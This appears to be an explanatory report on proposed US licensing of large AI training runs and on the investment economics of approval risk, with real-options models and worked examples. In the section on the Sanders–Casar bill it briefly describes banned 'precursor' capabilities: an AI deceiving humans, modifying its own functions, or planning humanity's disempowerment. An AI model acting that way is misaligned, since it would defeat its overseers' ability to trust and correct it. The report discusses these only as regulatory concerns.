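# How Discretionary Licensing of Large AI Training Runs Would Affect Developers' Investment

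## What would a licence for a training run require, and who has proposed one?

A licence for a training run is permission from a public authority to train a large AI model. The developer applies before training starts, officials examine the application, and training without a licence is illegal. Governments already license nuclear reactors and banks in roughly this way. The United States appears never to have had a general licensing requirement for AI training. Politicians and researchers have proposed one several times since 2023, most prominently in a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026.

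By the time a company is ready to start a large training run, it has usually hired researchers, collected data and reserved or bought chips. An official who can refuse to license the run can therefore influence investment decisions the company makes months or years earlier. The extent of that influence depends on what needs permission, who grants it and on what grounds, and the proposals differ widely on all three.

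### Training runs and compute thresholds

A *training run* is one continuous use of many chips to produce or substantially improve an AI model. The chips repeatedly pass data through the model, measure how far its output is from the desired output, and adjust the model's parameters (its internal numbers) to narrow the gap. *Inference* is running a finished model to answer users or do tasks. The same chips can often do either, so a government can forbid a training run without making the chips useless.

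*Compute* means computing capacity, or the amount of calculation done with it. The usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. For a large language model, engineers commonly estimate the compute of a training run as

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. Each token costs about two operations per parameter on the way forward through the model and about four when the corrections travel back. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of data thus needs about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

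A *compute threshold* is an amount of computation used in training above which a rule applies. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk above 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP). President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers to report runs above 10^26. Ten thousand chips, each running at 40 percent of a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second, would reach 10^25 FLOP in about 29 days. A hundred thousand of them would reach 10^25 in about three days and 10^26 in about 29.

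Legislators use compute because a developer can calculate it before the run, when nobody can yet test what the model will be able to do. But compute is a crude measure of danger. As training methods improve, more capable models fall under a fixed threshold, and as chips get cheaper, more ordinary projects exceed it. The law also has to define which computation counts towards the total, since a developer may train a model in several stages or use one model to generate training data for another.

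### Permission to train, permission to release, reporting and halting

People use "licensing" to mean several different powers to stop a developer. These powers apply at different stages, so they put different amounts of the developer's money at risk.

Under a permission to train, a developer may not begin the run until officials agree. Since there is no model to examine yet, officials can only judge the developer's plan, which covers how much compute it will use, how it will protect the parameters from theft, which tests it will do during the run and what it will do if a test goes badly. If officials refuse, the developer will have chips, staff and data but will not be allowed to train the model.

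If the law requires permission to release a model, the developer applies after training it. Officials can then test the trained model and make a better-informed decision, but the developer has already paid for the whole run. If they refuse, the developer's staff can still use the model to write software or help build the next one, unless the law also covers internal use.

Under registration and reporting rules, a developer can proceed without anyone's consent. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft in the House, takes this approach. According to National Law Review's *Tug of War* (2026), it would require frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish their procedures for assessing risk, report critical safety incidents within 15 days or 24 hours, depending on severity, and have independent organisations audit their compliance. President Trump's Executive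 Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 goes less far, setting up a voluntary arrangement under which developers may give the government access to an advanced model for up to 30 days before wider release. According to Mondaq's *AI* (2026), the order expressly disclaims any mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting of AI models.

Under a power to halt, a developer can start a training run without applying for permission, but the government may stop it later. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports on a House bill of July 2026 that would authorise the government to shut down or restrict risky AI models. Investors would always face the risk of a halt under such a power. Governments may also act against a model without a licensing statute, as with the June 2026 restriction on Anthropic's models.

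The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), another Sanders bill, would halt new data centers but not training itself, so a developer that already had enough chips could continue training.

### What makes a licence discretionary

Officials must grant *by-right approval* once the applicant has met the published requirements, but they may use their judgement to refuse a *discretionary licence* even then. A by-right system can be as strict as a discretionary one. It can demand very expensive security and a long list of tests, but a developer can read the list, work out the cost and decide whether the project would still be profitable. Under a discretionary licence, the same spending improves the chance of approval but doesn't guarantee it.

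Few licensing laws are purely rule-based or purely discretionary, and officials' discretion can be easy to miss. Criteria leave them far more to judge if training must be "safe" than if a model's parameters must be encrypted. An official who can move the licensing threshold also decides who has to apply. If the law sets no deadline, officials can end a project by not answering, because the chips lose value while the developer waits. Officials may also attach conditions to a licence, such as a smaller run or inspectors on site, that change what the project is worth. And if they can revoke a licence for broad reasons, the developer risks losing it throughout the run and afterwards, when most of the money has been spent.

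This creates two kinds of doubt. *Approval risk* is the chance that officials refuse or delay a particular application, or grant it on costly conditions. *Policy uncertainty* is doubt about what the rules will be. A threshold that can change creates policy uncertainty for a company planning a run just below it, even if the company never applies for a licence.

### Early proposals, 2023 to 2024

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, proposed to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee a new agency that would license AI efforts above a certain scale of capability and could revoke those licences. In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's leading Democrat and Republican, released a framework that called for a licensing regime under an independent oversight body. Its details mostly concerned registration, risk management and testing before deployment,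 so it was unclear whether "licensing" meant that developers would need approval before starting a training run. In the same Congress a group of senators introduced a bill, *To establish the Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office*, which would have placed that office in the Commerce Department but did not become law.

Cole Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024), an academic proposal for only the largest AI projects, sets out a fuller procedure that draws on how American regulators approve medicines and aircraft. The developer submits its plan and must wait for the regulator's approval before starting large-scale training. It may deploy the trained model only after the regulator has certified it on the basis of experiments. Monitoring continues after deployment.

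The planning and certification gates affect a developer's investment calculations differently. Suppose a plan has a 90 percent chance of approval, and a model trained under an approved plan has an 80 percent chance of certification (both numbers are invented). The developer then has a 72 percent chance of ending up with a product (0.9 × 0.8). A refusal at the planning gate costs far less than one at certification, because the developer has not yet used the compute. The planning gate can therefore reduce the expected loss if officials use it to reject projects that would have failed certification, or to fix in advance the tests that the finished model must pass. If they approve plans freely and leave all their judgement to certification, it mostly adds delay.

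### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The Sanders–Casar bill, H.R. 10538, combines a permanent ban, a temporary pause and a system of permits.

The ban covers artificial superintelligence, and no permit would lift it. Sanders and Casar's summary of 3 September 2026, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, applied the term to a system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across "a broad range" of domains or tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. It also applied the term to any system capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity. Their 23 September release, preserved in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, required the system to exceed human performance across most domains. This is considerably narrower, since a model about as good as a competent professional at many kinds of office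 work could meet the first definition but not the second.

The sponsors also target systems short of superintelligence that have what they call precursor characteristics. These include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes a ban on systems that display these characteristics, whereas *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes self-modification as a warning sign to watch for. The difference matters a lot to developers because they often learn whether a model can deceive people only by training it and then testing it. If a precursor makes a model illegal, a company could follow its plan exactly and still end up with a model it is not allowed to keep.

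The pause applies to "advanced" AI. According to Stan, the sponsors' section-by-section summary defines this as systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. The pause would begin at once and end when a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules. Until then, developers would have nobody to apply to. The pause has no fixed end date, so its length would depend on how fast a president nominated people, the Senate confirmed them and the department wrote its rules. A president who disliked the law could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty.

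Press accounts seem to disagree about what would need a permit after the pause. According to Stan, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. (Representative Pramila Jayapal's framework for a National AI Charter Act also uses the idea of a charter.) *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) likewise describes a permitting process for laboratories that want to work on advanced AI. But the Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, mentions federal approval only for deployment. Roll Call reports that firms would submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment.

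These accounts are compatible if the bill requires a charter for the company, a plan filed before each project, and approval of each model before release. The Associated Press would then have described only the last step. On that reading the Act would license training, because a company without a charter could not lawfully start a run above the threshold. The permission would apply to the company, however, much as a banking charter does, and it is unclear from the accounts whether the department could reject a chartered company's plan for a particular run.

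That gap matters a lot for investment. If companies need only file their plans, the department can first refuse a chartered developer's individual project only after the developer has paid for the training. If the department can reject plans, a refusal comes earlier and costs the developer less, but more projects may never begin. Roll Call lists both the plans and the final approval among the rules that the department would have to establish, so the department might settle part of this question only during rulemaking, after enactment.

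According to Wilkins, the threshold could also move as the technology changes, and the secretary in charge of the department would have total authority to define "advanced" AI. If Stan's account is also right, 10^25 is probably a starting point. A company that planned a run of 9 × 10^24 operations to avoid needing a licence would then be relying on the secretary not to lower the threshold.

Wilkins adds that laboratories would have to give the secretary complete access to their digital and physical infrastructure, including data centers. The penalties would be up to 20 years in prison, ten-year bans on individuals working in the industry, and what Sanders and Casar call the "corporate death penalty", which usually means the forced dissolution of a company. These are too severe for any large company to treat as a business expense. It is unclear from these accounts whether the charter would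 be fully discretionary, meaning that the department could refuse an applicant that had met every rule. The promise of "clear rules" suggests by-right approval, but the secretary's freedom to set the threshold suggests discretion.

### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

Hawley and Blumenthal's later Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938), differs from a licensing law, though people often mention it alongside licensing proposals. It would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy. Developers of advanced AI systems would have to take part and provide code, training data, model parameters and other information on request. Nobody could deploy an advanced system without complying. The fine for breaking either rule would be at least $1 million a day.

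The bill does not require approval to train. It does apply at the training stage, because its definition of a developer includes a person who takes steps to initiate a training run, so a company could have to give the department information long before it had anything to release. The definition of deployment covers only access "outside the custody of the developer", so internal use does not count as deployment.

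The bill does not create much of a permit to release a model either. The department would test the model and give the developer a formal report on its risks, but the bill sets no standard the model must meet. A developer that cooperated fully could still sell the model after a terrible report. Discretion remains over what information to request, which the Secretary of Energy decides, and over timing, since the bill sets no deadline for finishing a test.

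The bill could lead to a licence later. Within 360 days of enactment, the secretary would have to send Congress a recommended plan for permanent oversight, including standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements. Congress would then have to pass another law to put any of the plan into force.

| Proposal | Stage controlled | Who decides | Standard | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
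| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Development and release, after an initial pause | New Department of Artificial Intelligence | Rules the department has yet to write; superintelligence banned outright | Introduced September 2026 |
| *Certified Safe* | Training, then release | A regulator | Approved plan; then experiments showing the model is safe | Academic proposal |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Release | Department of Energy | Participation in testing; no passing grade | Introduced September 2025 |
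| Great American AI Act | None; reporting and audit | Federal AI standards centre and independent auditors | Published risk procedures and incident reports | Discussion draft |
| House "kill switch" bill | Halting or restricting a model | Federal government | Risk posed by the model | Unveiled July 2026 |
| Executive Order 14409 | None; voluntary access before release | Developer chooses to take part | Classified cybersecurity benchmarks decide which models qualify | Signed June 2026 |

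Of the proposals in the table, only the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act and *Certified Safe* would require developers to get permission before a large training run. As noted earlier, it is unclear whether the Act's permission requirement applies to individual runs.

### After the November 2026 elections

When the Sanders–Casar bill appeared, the Associated Press noted that it was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. The elections improved its chances somewhat. Wilkins wrote on 11 November that the bill was gaining support among the incoming Democratic majority, including from Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, who was pushing for it, though he was unsure whether moderate Democrats would support it. Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona wants a pause and a ban on superintelligence at the top of the party's agenda. Later in November, after Meta's chief AI officer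 warned publicly that superintelligence was arriving, she argued that action could not wait until 2027, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

H.R. 10538 and S. 2938 will both lapse if they have not passed by the time the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors would then have to introduce them again. S. 2938, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, had made little progress by June 2026, when Legisletter's *S. 2938* still recorded no floor debate on it nine months after its introduction.

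A Democratic majority would also face a possible veto from Trump, which takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override. His administration has given no sign of softening its position on AI regulation. On 5 November the Justice Department announced a task force on "super intelligence", the president's preferred term for AI. Its duties include advising on legislative proposals that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation", according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*.

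A federal licence for training therefore looks unlikely before Trump's term ends in January 2029, unless he changes his mind or a serious accident leads Congress to pass a licensing law. Until such a law passes, developers in the United States face policy uncertainty about training licences but no approval risk, because there is no licence to apply for. But companies commit to data centers and chips years ahead, and some of those they order now will still be in service under the next president. Would-be successors to Trump were already publishing AI plans in September 2026.

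## Why would uncertain approval make a developer wait or give up?

A developer that fears refusal can protect itself by waiting for approval before it spends. Whether waiting makes sense depends on how likely refusal is, how much of its early spending the developer would lose if refused, and how much the delay would cost. If the developer can delay spending until officials decide, it risks only the cost of applying, so it has little reason to give up a project that would be profitable if approved. It is more likely to give up when it must spend heavily before the decision or when the project was barely profitable to begin with.

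These conclusions come from the economics of irreversible investment, which took shape in the 1980s. A firm that invests today gives up the chance to invest later, when it may know more. The value of keeping that chance is called the *option value of waiting*. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) explains that this value exists when at least part of the spending cannot be recovered and the firm can postpone it while information arrives.

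### Why only bad news counts towards waiting

ACIL Tasman's *Real Options* (2013), a consultancy's submission to an Australian inquiry into approvals for major projects, gives a simple example. A plant costs $3 million to build. This year it would bring in $2.5 million in revenue and cost $2 million to run. Next year its revenue will either rise to $4 million or fall to $1 million, with equal probability, and stay there until the plant closes two years later. The firm discounts future money at 10 percent a year.

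If the firm builds now, the project's net present value (expected future receipts less costs, discounted to today) is -$1.26 million. If the firm waits a year and builds only if revenue has risen, it can expect a gain of $1.12 million. Waiting is better by $2.38 million because the firm avoids being stuck with a plant that loses money every year.

Now suppose revenue in the good outcome is $40 million instead of $4 million. Building now has an expected value of $43.5 million, so a firm that invested whenever net present value was positive would go ahead. But waiting is worth $45.9 million, which is better by the same $2.38 million as before. The size of the rise doesn't affect when the firm should build, because if revenue rises, the firm will have a plant whether it waited or not.

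Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, proved this in general terms. His rule is to invest now only if

cost of delay > probability that new information will reveal a mistake × size of the mistake

where the size of the mistake is what the firm would then pay to undo its investment. Good news doesn't appear on the right-hand side at all. The rule doesn't depend on a dislike of risk either, and Bernanke shows that even a firm that enjoys gambling would follow it. Economists call this the *bad news principle*, which Maoz traces to Bernanke's published article of 1983.

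For a developer waiting for a licence, the bad news is a refusal. The prospect of a very profitable model can still make the developer hurry, since each month of delay then costs more, but it doesn't reduce what the developer would lose if officials refused.

In Bernanke's main example, a country that imports energy doesn't know whether a new cartel of exporters will last. Firms can buy machinery that either uses a lot of energy or saves it. He shows that investment can collapse even though buying machinery looks better than holding cash, because a firm that chooses now may choose the wrong kind. A developer that doesn't know whether a compute threshold will be 10^25 or 10^26 operations has a similar problem. It could design a data center for one enormous training run or for smaller runs and inference, and the better choice depends on a rule that doesn't exist yet.

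### The standard investment threshold

McDonald and Siegel (1982), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, calculated how much more than its cost a project must be worth before a firm should stop waiting. In the simplest version, the firm can pay a fixed cost *I* at any time to get a project worth *V*, and it can't recover the money afterwards. *V* changes unpredictably. It grows at an average rate of α a year (or shrinks, if α is negative), and σ measures the volatility of its yearly percentage changes. The firm discounts future money at a rate *r*, which must be higher than α. It should invest as soon as *V* reaches the threshold

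*H* = *I* × β / (β − 1)

where β is the number greater than 1 that solves

½σ²β(β − 1) + αβ − *r* = 0

β summarises how the other three quantities combine. When volatility rises, β falls towards 1, and the multiple β/(β − 1) gets larger. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's 1994 textbook, *Investment under Uncertainty*, made this the standard treatment. Dosi and Moretto (2010), in *Licences, "Use or Lose" Provisions and the Time of Investment*, write the same rule in terms of yearly cash flow: the firm invests once that reaches β/(β − 1) × (*r* − α) × *I*. The two versions are equivalent because a cash flow of *x* a year that grows at α for ever is worth *x*/(*r* − α) today.

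The multiple can be large. McDonald and Siegel's best-known case assumes a discount rate of 2 percent, no average growth, and σ² of 0.02, or a volatility of about 14 percent a year. That is lower than the 20 percent they give for the stock market. β is then 2, so a firm should invest in a $1 billion project only once it is worth $2 billion. Even when the project is worth exactly what it costs, the right to invest later is worth 25 cents per dollar of cost.

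But the multiple falls quickly if the opportunity loses value while the firm waits. If *V* shrinks by 5 percent a year, McDonald and Siegel's multiple drops from 2 to 1.2, and at 25 percent a year it drops to 1.04. Plans for AI models are probably closer to the 25 percent case, since a model that would lead the market this year may be ordinary next year. However, the value of an AI model is also much harder to predict, which raises the multiple. With a volatility of 50 percent (a figure chosen for illustration), a discount rate of 5 percent and the same 25 percent yearly decline, the multiple is about 1.5. So even without a licensing requirement, a developer has some reason to hold back from a project that looks only slightly profitable.

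McDonald and Siegel also allowed for a sudden event that makes the opportunity worthless, such as a rival's invention. A yearly chance λ of such an event has the same effect on the threshold as adding λ to the discount rate. In their best-known case, a 10 percent chance would reduce the multiple from 2 to 1.33. An option that may soon disappear is less worth keeping, which is one reason the threat of a future ban can make a developer hurry.

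Waiting has no value if the firm can always get its money back. Since chips have other uses, a model of licensing needs to allow for spending that is only partly sunk.

### A model of one licence application

A licence decision is simpler than the constantly changing values in McDonald and Siegel's model, because the developer receives a single yes or no some time after applying. In the following illustration, which uses invented numbers, a developer applies for a licence and must choose whether to make its main commitments before or after the decision.

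- *I* is the cost of those commitments, which cover computing capacity, data and staff. The training run itself can't start without the licence, so its running costs are not part of *I*.
- *V* is what the project is worth if officials approve it, after those running costs.
- *p* is the probability of approval.
- *s* is the *sunk share*, the fraction of *I* that the developer can't recover or reuse after a refusal.
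- *d* is the fraction of the profit that remains if the developer commits only after approval. If the delay costs it a tenth of the profit, *d* is 0.9.
- *c* is the cost of applying.

If the developer commits early, its expected payoff is

*p*(*V* − *I*) − (1 − *p*)*sI* − *c*

The first term is the profit if officials approve, and the second is the wasted spending if they refuse. If the developer waits for the decision, its expected payoff is

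*dp*(*V* − *I*) − *c*

It wastes nothing on a refusal, but it loses part of the profit from an approval. The cost of applying is the same either way, so committing early is better only if

(1 − *d*)*p*(*V* − *I*) > (1 − *p*)*sI*

This is Bernanke's rule again, with the expected cost of delay on the left side and the probability of a mistake multiplied by its size on the right.

Suppose *I* is $1 billion, *V* is $2 billion and the probability of approval is 70 percent. If waiting costs a tenth of the profit, the expected cost of delay is $70 million. Committing early wastes an expected $300 million × *s*, where *s* is the share of its commitments the developer would lose on refusal. The developer should therefore wait if *s* is more than about 23 percent. If waiting costs 30 percent of the profit, that cut-off rises to 70 percent.

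The cut-off is very sensitive to the chance of approval, *p*, because it depends on the odds, *p*/(1 − *p*). The table shows the largest sunk share at which the developer should still commit before the decision.

| Chance of approval | Delay costs 10% of profit | Delay costs 30% of profit |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 70% | 0.23 | 0.70 |
| 90% | 0.90 | Commits at any sunk share |

With a 90 percent chance of approval, a developer that expects to lose a tenth of its profit through delay would commit early unless nearly all the money were sunk. At 50 percent, it would wait unless it could recover at least nine-tenths of the money. So occasional refusals may hardly change when developers invest, but an even chance of refusal would make most of them wait. The cut-off also depends on the profit margin, and would drop from 23 percent to about 5 percent if *V* were $1.2 billion instead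 of $2 billion.

Faster decisions can reduce a developer's investment before approval while making it better off. Suppose a developer has a sunk share of one half and a 70 percent chance of approval. If the delay costs 30 percent of the profit, it commits early, with an expected payoff of $550 million before the cost of applying. If officials speed up so that the delay costs only 10 percent, it waits, and its expected payoff rises to $630 million. An observer would see less investment before licence decisions and might conclude that the faster process had discouraged the developer, even though its expected payoff rose by $80 million.

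### When the developer gives up

The developer abandons the project if both payoffs are negative, which is rare in this model. A developer that can wait risks only *c*, so it should apply whenever *dp*(*V* − *I*) is greater than *c*. If applying costs $20 million and delay reduces the $1 billion profit by a tenth, it is worth applying even if the chance of approval is only 3 percent.

Waiting isn't always possible, though. Power connections and chips can take so long to get that a developer that ordered them only after approval would finish with an obsolete model. In that case *d* is close to zero. Officials may also want to inspect the actual data center or meet the security team before approving anything, so the developer has to spend much of *I* to make a credible application.

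If the developer must commit before the decision, it should go ahead only if the probability of approval is greater than

(*sI* + *c*) / (*V* − *I* + *sI*)

If half the cost is sunk and the application costs $20 million, the developer needs at least a 35 percent chance of approval to justify the project worth $2 billion, and at least 74 percent for the one worth $1.2 billion. Under the same licensing requirement, a company could therefore go ahead with its most promising project but drop a more ordinary one.

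A regulator could reduce this problem by giving a provisional answer early. ACIL Tasman recommends something similar for large construction projects, with a preliminary assessment that identifies the main issues and a detailed one shortly before the project goes ahead. An early answer helps only if it reliably predicts the final one. A developer that spends $1 billion after a vague expression of support still faces most of the original risk.

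The model treats the licensing decision as a yes or no, although officials may approve a smaller run or add expensive conditions. It also assumes that the developer cares only about average outcomes. That may be nearly true of a large company with many projects, but a start-up that would go bankrupt after one refusal would be more cautious, and so would its lenders.

### Comparing a certain cost with a chance of refusal

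Any licence that costs money or blocks some projects lowers expected profit, so it discourages some investment even without uncertainty. Comparing two licences that lower expected profit by the same amount helps show what discretion adds.

If approval is by right but meeting the published requirements costs $300 million, the developer in the example makes $700 million for certain ($1 billion less $300 million). If compliance is free but officials refuse 30 percent of applications, the developer also expects $700 million (70 percent of $1 billion), provided none of its early spending is sunk. If a share *s* of that spending is sunk, a developer that commits early expects $300 million × *s* less, which is $150 million less when half is sunk.

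But the developer can limit this loss by waiting, which costs $70 million if the delay takes a tenth of its profit. The extra loss is therefore at most $70 million, compared with the $300 million that both licences take away. If a slower decision takes 30 percent of the profit, the limit rises to $210 million, so in this example slow decisions make discretion much more expensive.

A discretionary licence doesn't always stop more projects than a by-right licence with the same average cost. If a marginal project would make a profit of only $100 million, a by-right licence with a fixed compliance cost of $300 million would end it, but a discretionary licence with a 30 percent chance of refusal would not, as long as the developer can wait for the decision and applying is cheap.

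Stokey's *Wait-and-see* (2016) gives a clearer case of uncertainty stopping investment without any fall in expected profit. Its model firm pays tax at 25 percent and learns that in six months the rate will either fall to 15 percent, with a 55 percent chance, or rise to 35 percent, with a 45 percent chance. The expected new rate is 24 percent, slightly below the current one, yet the firm stops investing for the whole six months. It stores up projects and cash, then carries out many of the projects at once when it learns the rate, spending more on each if the rate is low. If it had known the new rate from the start, it would have begun adjusting immediately. But Stokey says the firm gains little by waiting in this example, so a long pause in investment doesn't prove that uncertainty is doing a firm much harm.

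### What a developer can learn by waiting

Waiting has option value only if it brings information that could change the decision. Approval risk is quite different from policy uncertainty in this respect, because a developer mostly has to apply to find out whether it will be approved. If it postpones its application for a year, it will be a year late and know little more about its chances. A developer that wants to wait does better to apply at once and hold back its spending until it has an answer.

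Pindyck (1992), in *Investments of Uncertain Cost*, draws a similar distinction for construction. A firm learns how difficult a project is only by working on it, which is a reason to start, but it will learn the future price of materials whether or not it starts, which is a reason to wait. Applying for a licence resembles the first case, while the content of a future law resembles the second, because a developer will learn it from Congress or the regulator without doing anything.

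A developer can also learn something about how officials use their discretion when they approve a rival's training run. *Strategic Learning and Corporate Investment*, a study of gas drilling, suggests that firms in most industries have some incentive to wait and learn from their peers, although researchers can rarely separate this incentive from other strategic motives.

A developer seeking a training licence may have little incentive to wait and watch how its rivals' applications fare. Suppose the developer in the example thinks it is equally likely to face a strict regulator, who approves half of all applications, or a lenient one, who approves 90 percent. Half of its early spending is sunk. If it applies at once and holds back its money, it can expect $630 million before the cost of applying. If it first spends a period watching its rivals, which loses it a tenth of its profit, it can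 expect about $585 million, even if watching reveals exactly which regulator it faces. Watching would make more sense if applications were very expensive, or if a refusal damaged a company's later applications. Discretion also makes other companies' results less useful as a guide, because an unexplained refusal might reflect something peculiar to one applicant, whereas an approval under published requirements shows everyone what is enough.

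Policy uncertainty gives a developer a stronger reason to wait only if the uncertainty is likely to be resolved soon. Stokey proves that in her model, uncertainty about a one-time policy change on a known date always causes some delay. If the date is far away, however, the delay starts only as it approaches. If the date is unknown and the change is unlikely to come soon, the firm doesn't delay at all. Bernanke had earlier concluded that uncertainty doesn't affect when a firm invests if it probably won't be reduced soon.

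On this reasoning, American developers have little reason to postpone projects now, because a federal licence is unlikely before 2029. In a rough example using the model, a developer would lose half of its $1 billion commitment if a ban arrived, and a tenth of its $1 billion profit if it waited a year. It should wait only if the chance of a ban during that year is above about 17 percent, assuming the project would be safe after that. A more distant licence could still reduce investment in long-lived data centers by lowering their expected value, but waiting a year would do little to show whether the licence will be introduced.

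Stokey's model implies that if a bill came close to passing, developers would put off new commitments in the months before the vote, then make those still worthwhile in a burst once the rules were known. The open-ended pause in the Sanders–Casar bill would be harder to plan for, because developers couldn't resolve their uncertainty about approval by applying during the pause.

Stokey's result also requires that the project still be available after the delay. She gives the example of a retailer with its own sites for new shops. If several firms could take the same opportunity, she notes, they would race to be first rather than wait. Frontier AI falls between these cases, because a company's researchers and methods are partly its own, but several companies are trying to sell similar models to the same customers. A licence that delayed all of them equally would weaken the race among them, though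 it wouldn't slow a competitor abroad.

### Evidence from Texas oil drilling

Economists have had trouble testing this theory because the events that make firms uncertain, such as recessions, usually make investment less profitable too. According to Stokey, some studies of uncertainty and the wider economy find substantial effects and others find small ones. Oil drilling allows a cleaner test because a company cannot recover most of the cost of a well once it has drilled it, can usually choose to drill later, and operates in an industry where financial markets provide a measure of how uncertain the oil price is.

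Kellogg (2014), in *The Effect of Uncertainty on Investment*, studied how uncertainty about oil prices affected drilling in Texas. He concentrated on oil fields with a single operator, where a company could wait without a neighbour draining the oil first. He measured uncertainty from the prices of options on oil futures, which are more expensive when traders expect larger price movements. He built a model of when a profit-maximising company would drill and compared its predictions with what companies did.

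The drilling companies responded to changes in expected volatility by about as much as was optimal under the theory. Volatility expected by traders explained drilling better than measures based on past prices, which suggests that the companies were looking ahead. Kellogg also found that a company that ignored changes in expected volatility would lose an economically significant amount. McDonald and Siegel's best-known case illustrates how large the optimal response can be. In that case, doubling the variance (σ²) from 0.02 to 0.04 would raise the investment threshold from 2 times the cost to about 2.6 times.

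This is good evidence that firms with sunk costs and secure opportunities do wait when they should, but it is weaker evidence about AI developers. An oil company can watch the price every day and drill when it likes, whereas a developer gets one decision from officials, who may take account of how it behaves in the meantime. A drilled well also has little use except producing oil, but a developer that has bought chips can rent them out or use them for inference if it is refused. The developer may therefore have much less reason to wait than a driller with the same amount of money at stake.

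## When would approval risk make a developer move sooner?

Approval risk can also make a developer act earlier than it otherwise would. A slow review is a reason to apply early, and a long construction period is a reason to start building before officials decide. If a developer expects a new rule that would exempt projects already under way, it has reason to start the training run itself sooner. Starting a run early puts much more money at risk than applying early, because it commits the developer to the whole project rather than to little more than the cost of an application.

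### Applying early when the review is slow

*Environmental Impact Assessment and Investment under Uncertainty* (Saphores, Gravel and Bernard, 2003) models a firm that must pay for a regulatory review and wait for the result before it can build. The firm chooses when to apply and, if officials approve, when to start building. It cannot recover the money it spends on building, and the yearly benefit from the finished project grows on average but changes unpredictably.

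The simplest version leaves out the unpredictable changes. The firm should then apply once the yearly benefit reaches

*x* = *r* × (*c*/*p* + *I*e^(−*rR*)) × e^((*r* − α)(*R* + *B*))

where *c* is the cost of applying, *p* the chance of approval, *I* the cost of building, *R* the length of the review in years, *B* the construction time, *r* the discount rate and α the growth rate of the benefit. A longer review has two opposite effects. It postpones the building cost, which makes the project cheaper in today's money, but it also postpones the benefits.

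The paper applies its model to Hydro-Québec's 1998 proposal for a 1,250-megawatt power link to Ontario. The utility expected to spend C$185 million and two years on construction, after a review that could take two years and cost C$2 million. The calculation assumes a 50 percent chance of approval, benefits that grow by 2 percent a year, and a discount rate of 10 percent. Under the model, Hydro-Québec should apply once the link would earn about C$21.4 million a year. If the review took four years, this threshold would drop to C$20.7 million, and Hydro-Québec would apply about 20 months sooner. Construction would still start about three months later because of the longer review.

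A lower chance of approval makes the firm apply later. If the chance fell from 75 to 25 percent, Hydro-Québec would wait about 20 months longer. The chance of approval enters the formula only through *c*/*p*, the amount the firm spends on applications for each approval it gets. If applying were free, the chance of approval wouldn't affect when the firm should apply.

When the model includes the unpredictable changes again, the result depends on how long an approval lasts. If approval never expires, greater uncertainty makes the firm apply sooner throughout the range tested, because the firm wants to have permission already if benefits jump and needn't build if they fall. If approval expires, the firm waits until the project looks more attractive before applying, and the shorter the approval, the longer it waits. With a seven-year approval, more uncertainty at first delays the application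 and brings it forward only when uncertainty is already high.

Firms with lasting approvals also wait for higher benefits before building than firms whose approvals will soon expire. A regulator that grants lasting approvals could therefore receive many early applications for projects that start late or never.

A training licence would encourage developers to apply early if applying was cheap, officials accepted a plan before the chips were in place, and the approval stayed valid until they were ready to train. The company charter in the Sanders–Casar bill might work this way, since a company could apply for one before it had planned any particular run. Approval for a detailed design on a named cluster of chips would be much harder to get in advance.

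The power link's benefits grow while the firm waits, whereas an AI model's benefits may stay flat or fall if rivals will soon match it. In that case, a longer review would always raise the benefit needed to justify an application. A developer would still have to apply well before its planned start date, but fewer projects would be worth applying for.

### Building before the decision

Bar-Ilan and Strange's *Investment Lags* (1996) showed that when construction takes a long time, uncertainty can hasten investment rather than delay it. A firm that waits for high prices before starting a plant may open it after prices have fallen. If it starts now and prices collapse, it can limit its loss by abandoning the project.

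In *Time-to-Build and the Inverse U-Shape Investment-Uncertainty Relationship*, Maoz (2008) modified Bar-Ilan and Strange's model to give it an exact solution. In the modified model, uncertainty discourages investment as usual when construction is quick, but when construction takes long enough, some uncertainty encourages investment and a lot discourages it. Saphores and colleagues also included construction time but assumed that the firm never loses the opportunity, and in their model a firm with approval still builds later when uncertainty rises. They concluded that Bar-Ilan and Strange's result depends more on abandonment than on construction time.

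The evidence is mixed. According to Jeon's *Time-to-Build, Regulation, and Investment* (2024), Marmer and Slade (2018) found that uncertainty encouraged investment in American copper mining where projects took time to build. But when they estimated Bar-Ilan and Strange's full model on the industry, the relationship between uncertainty and investment was nonlinear.

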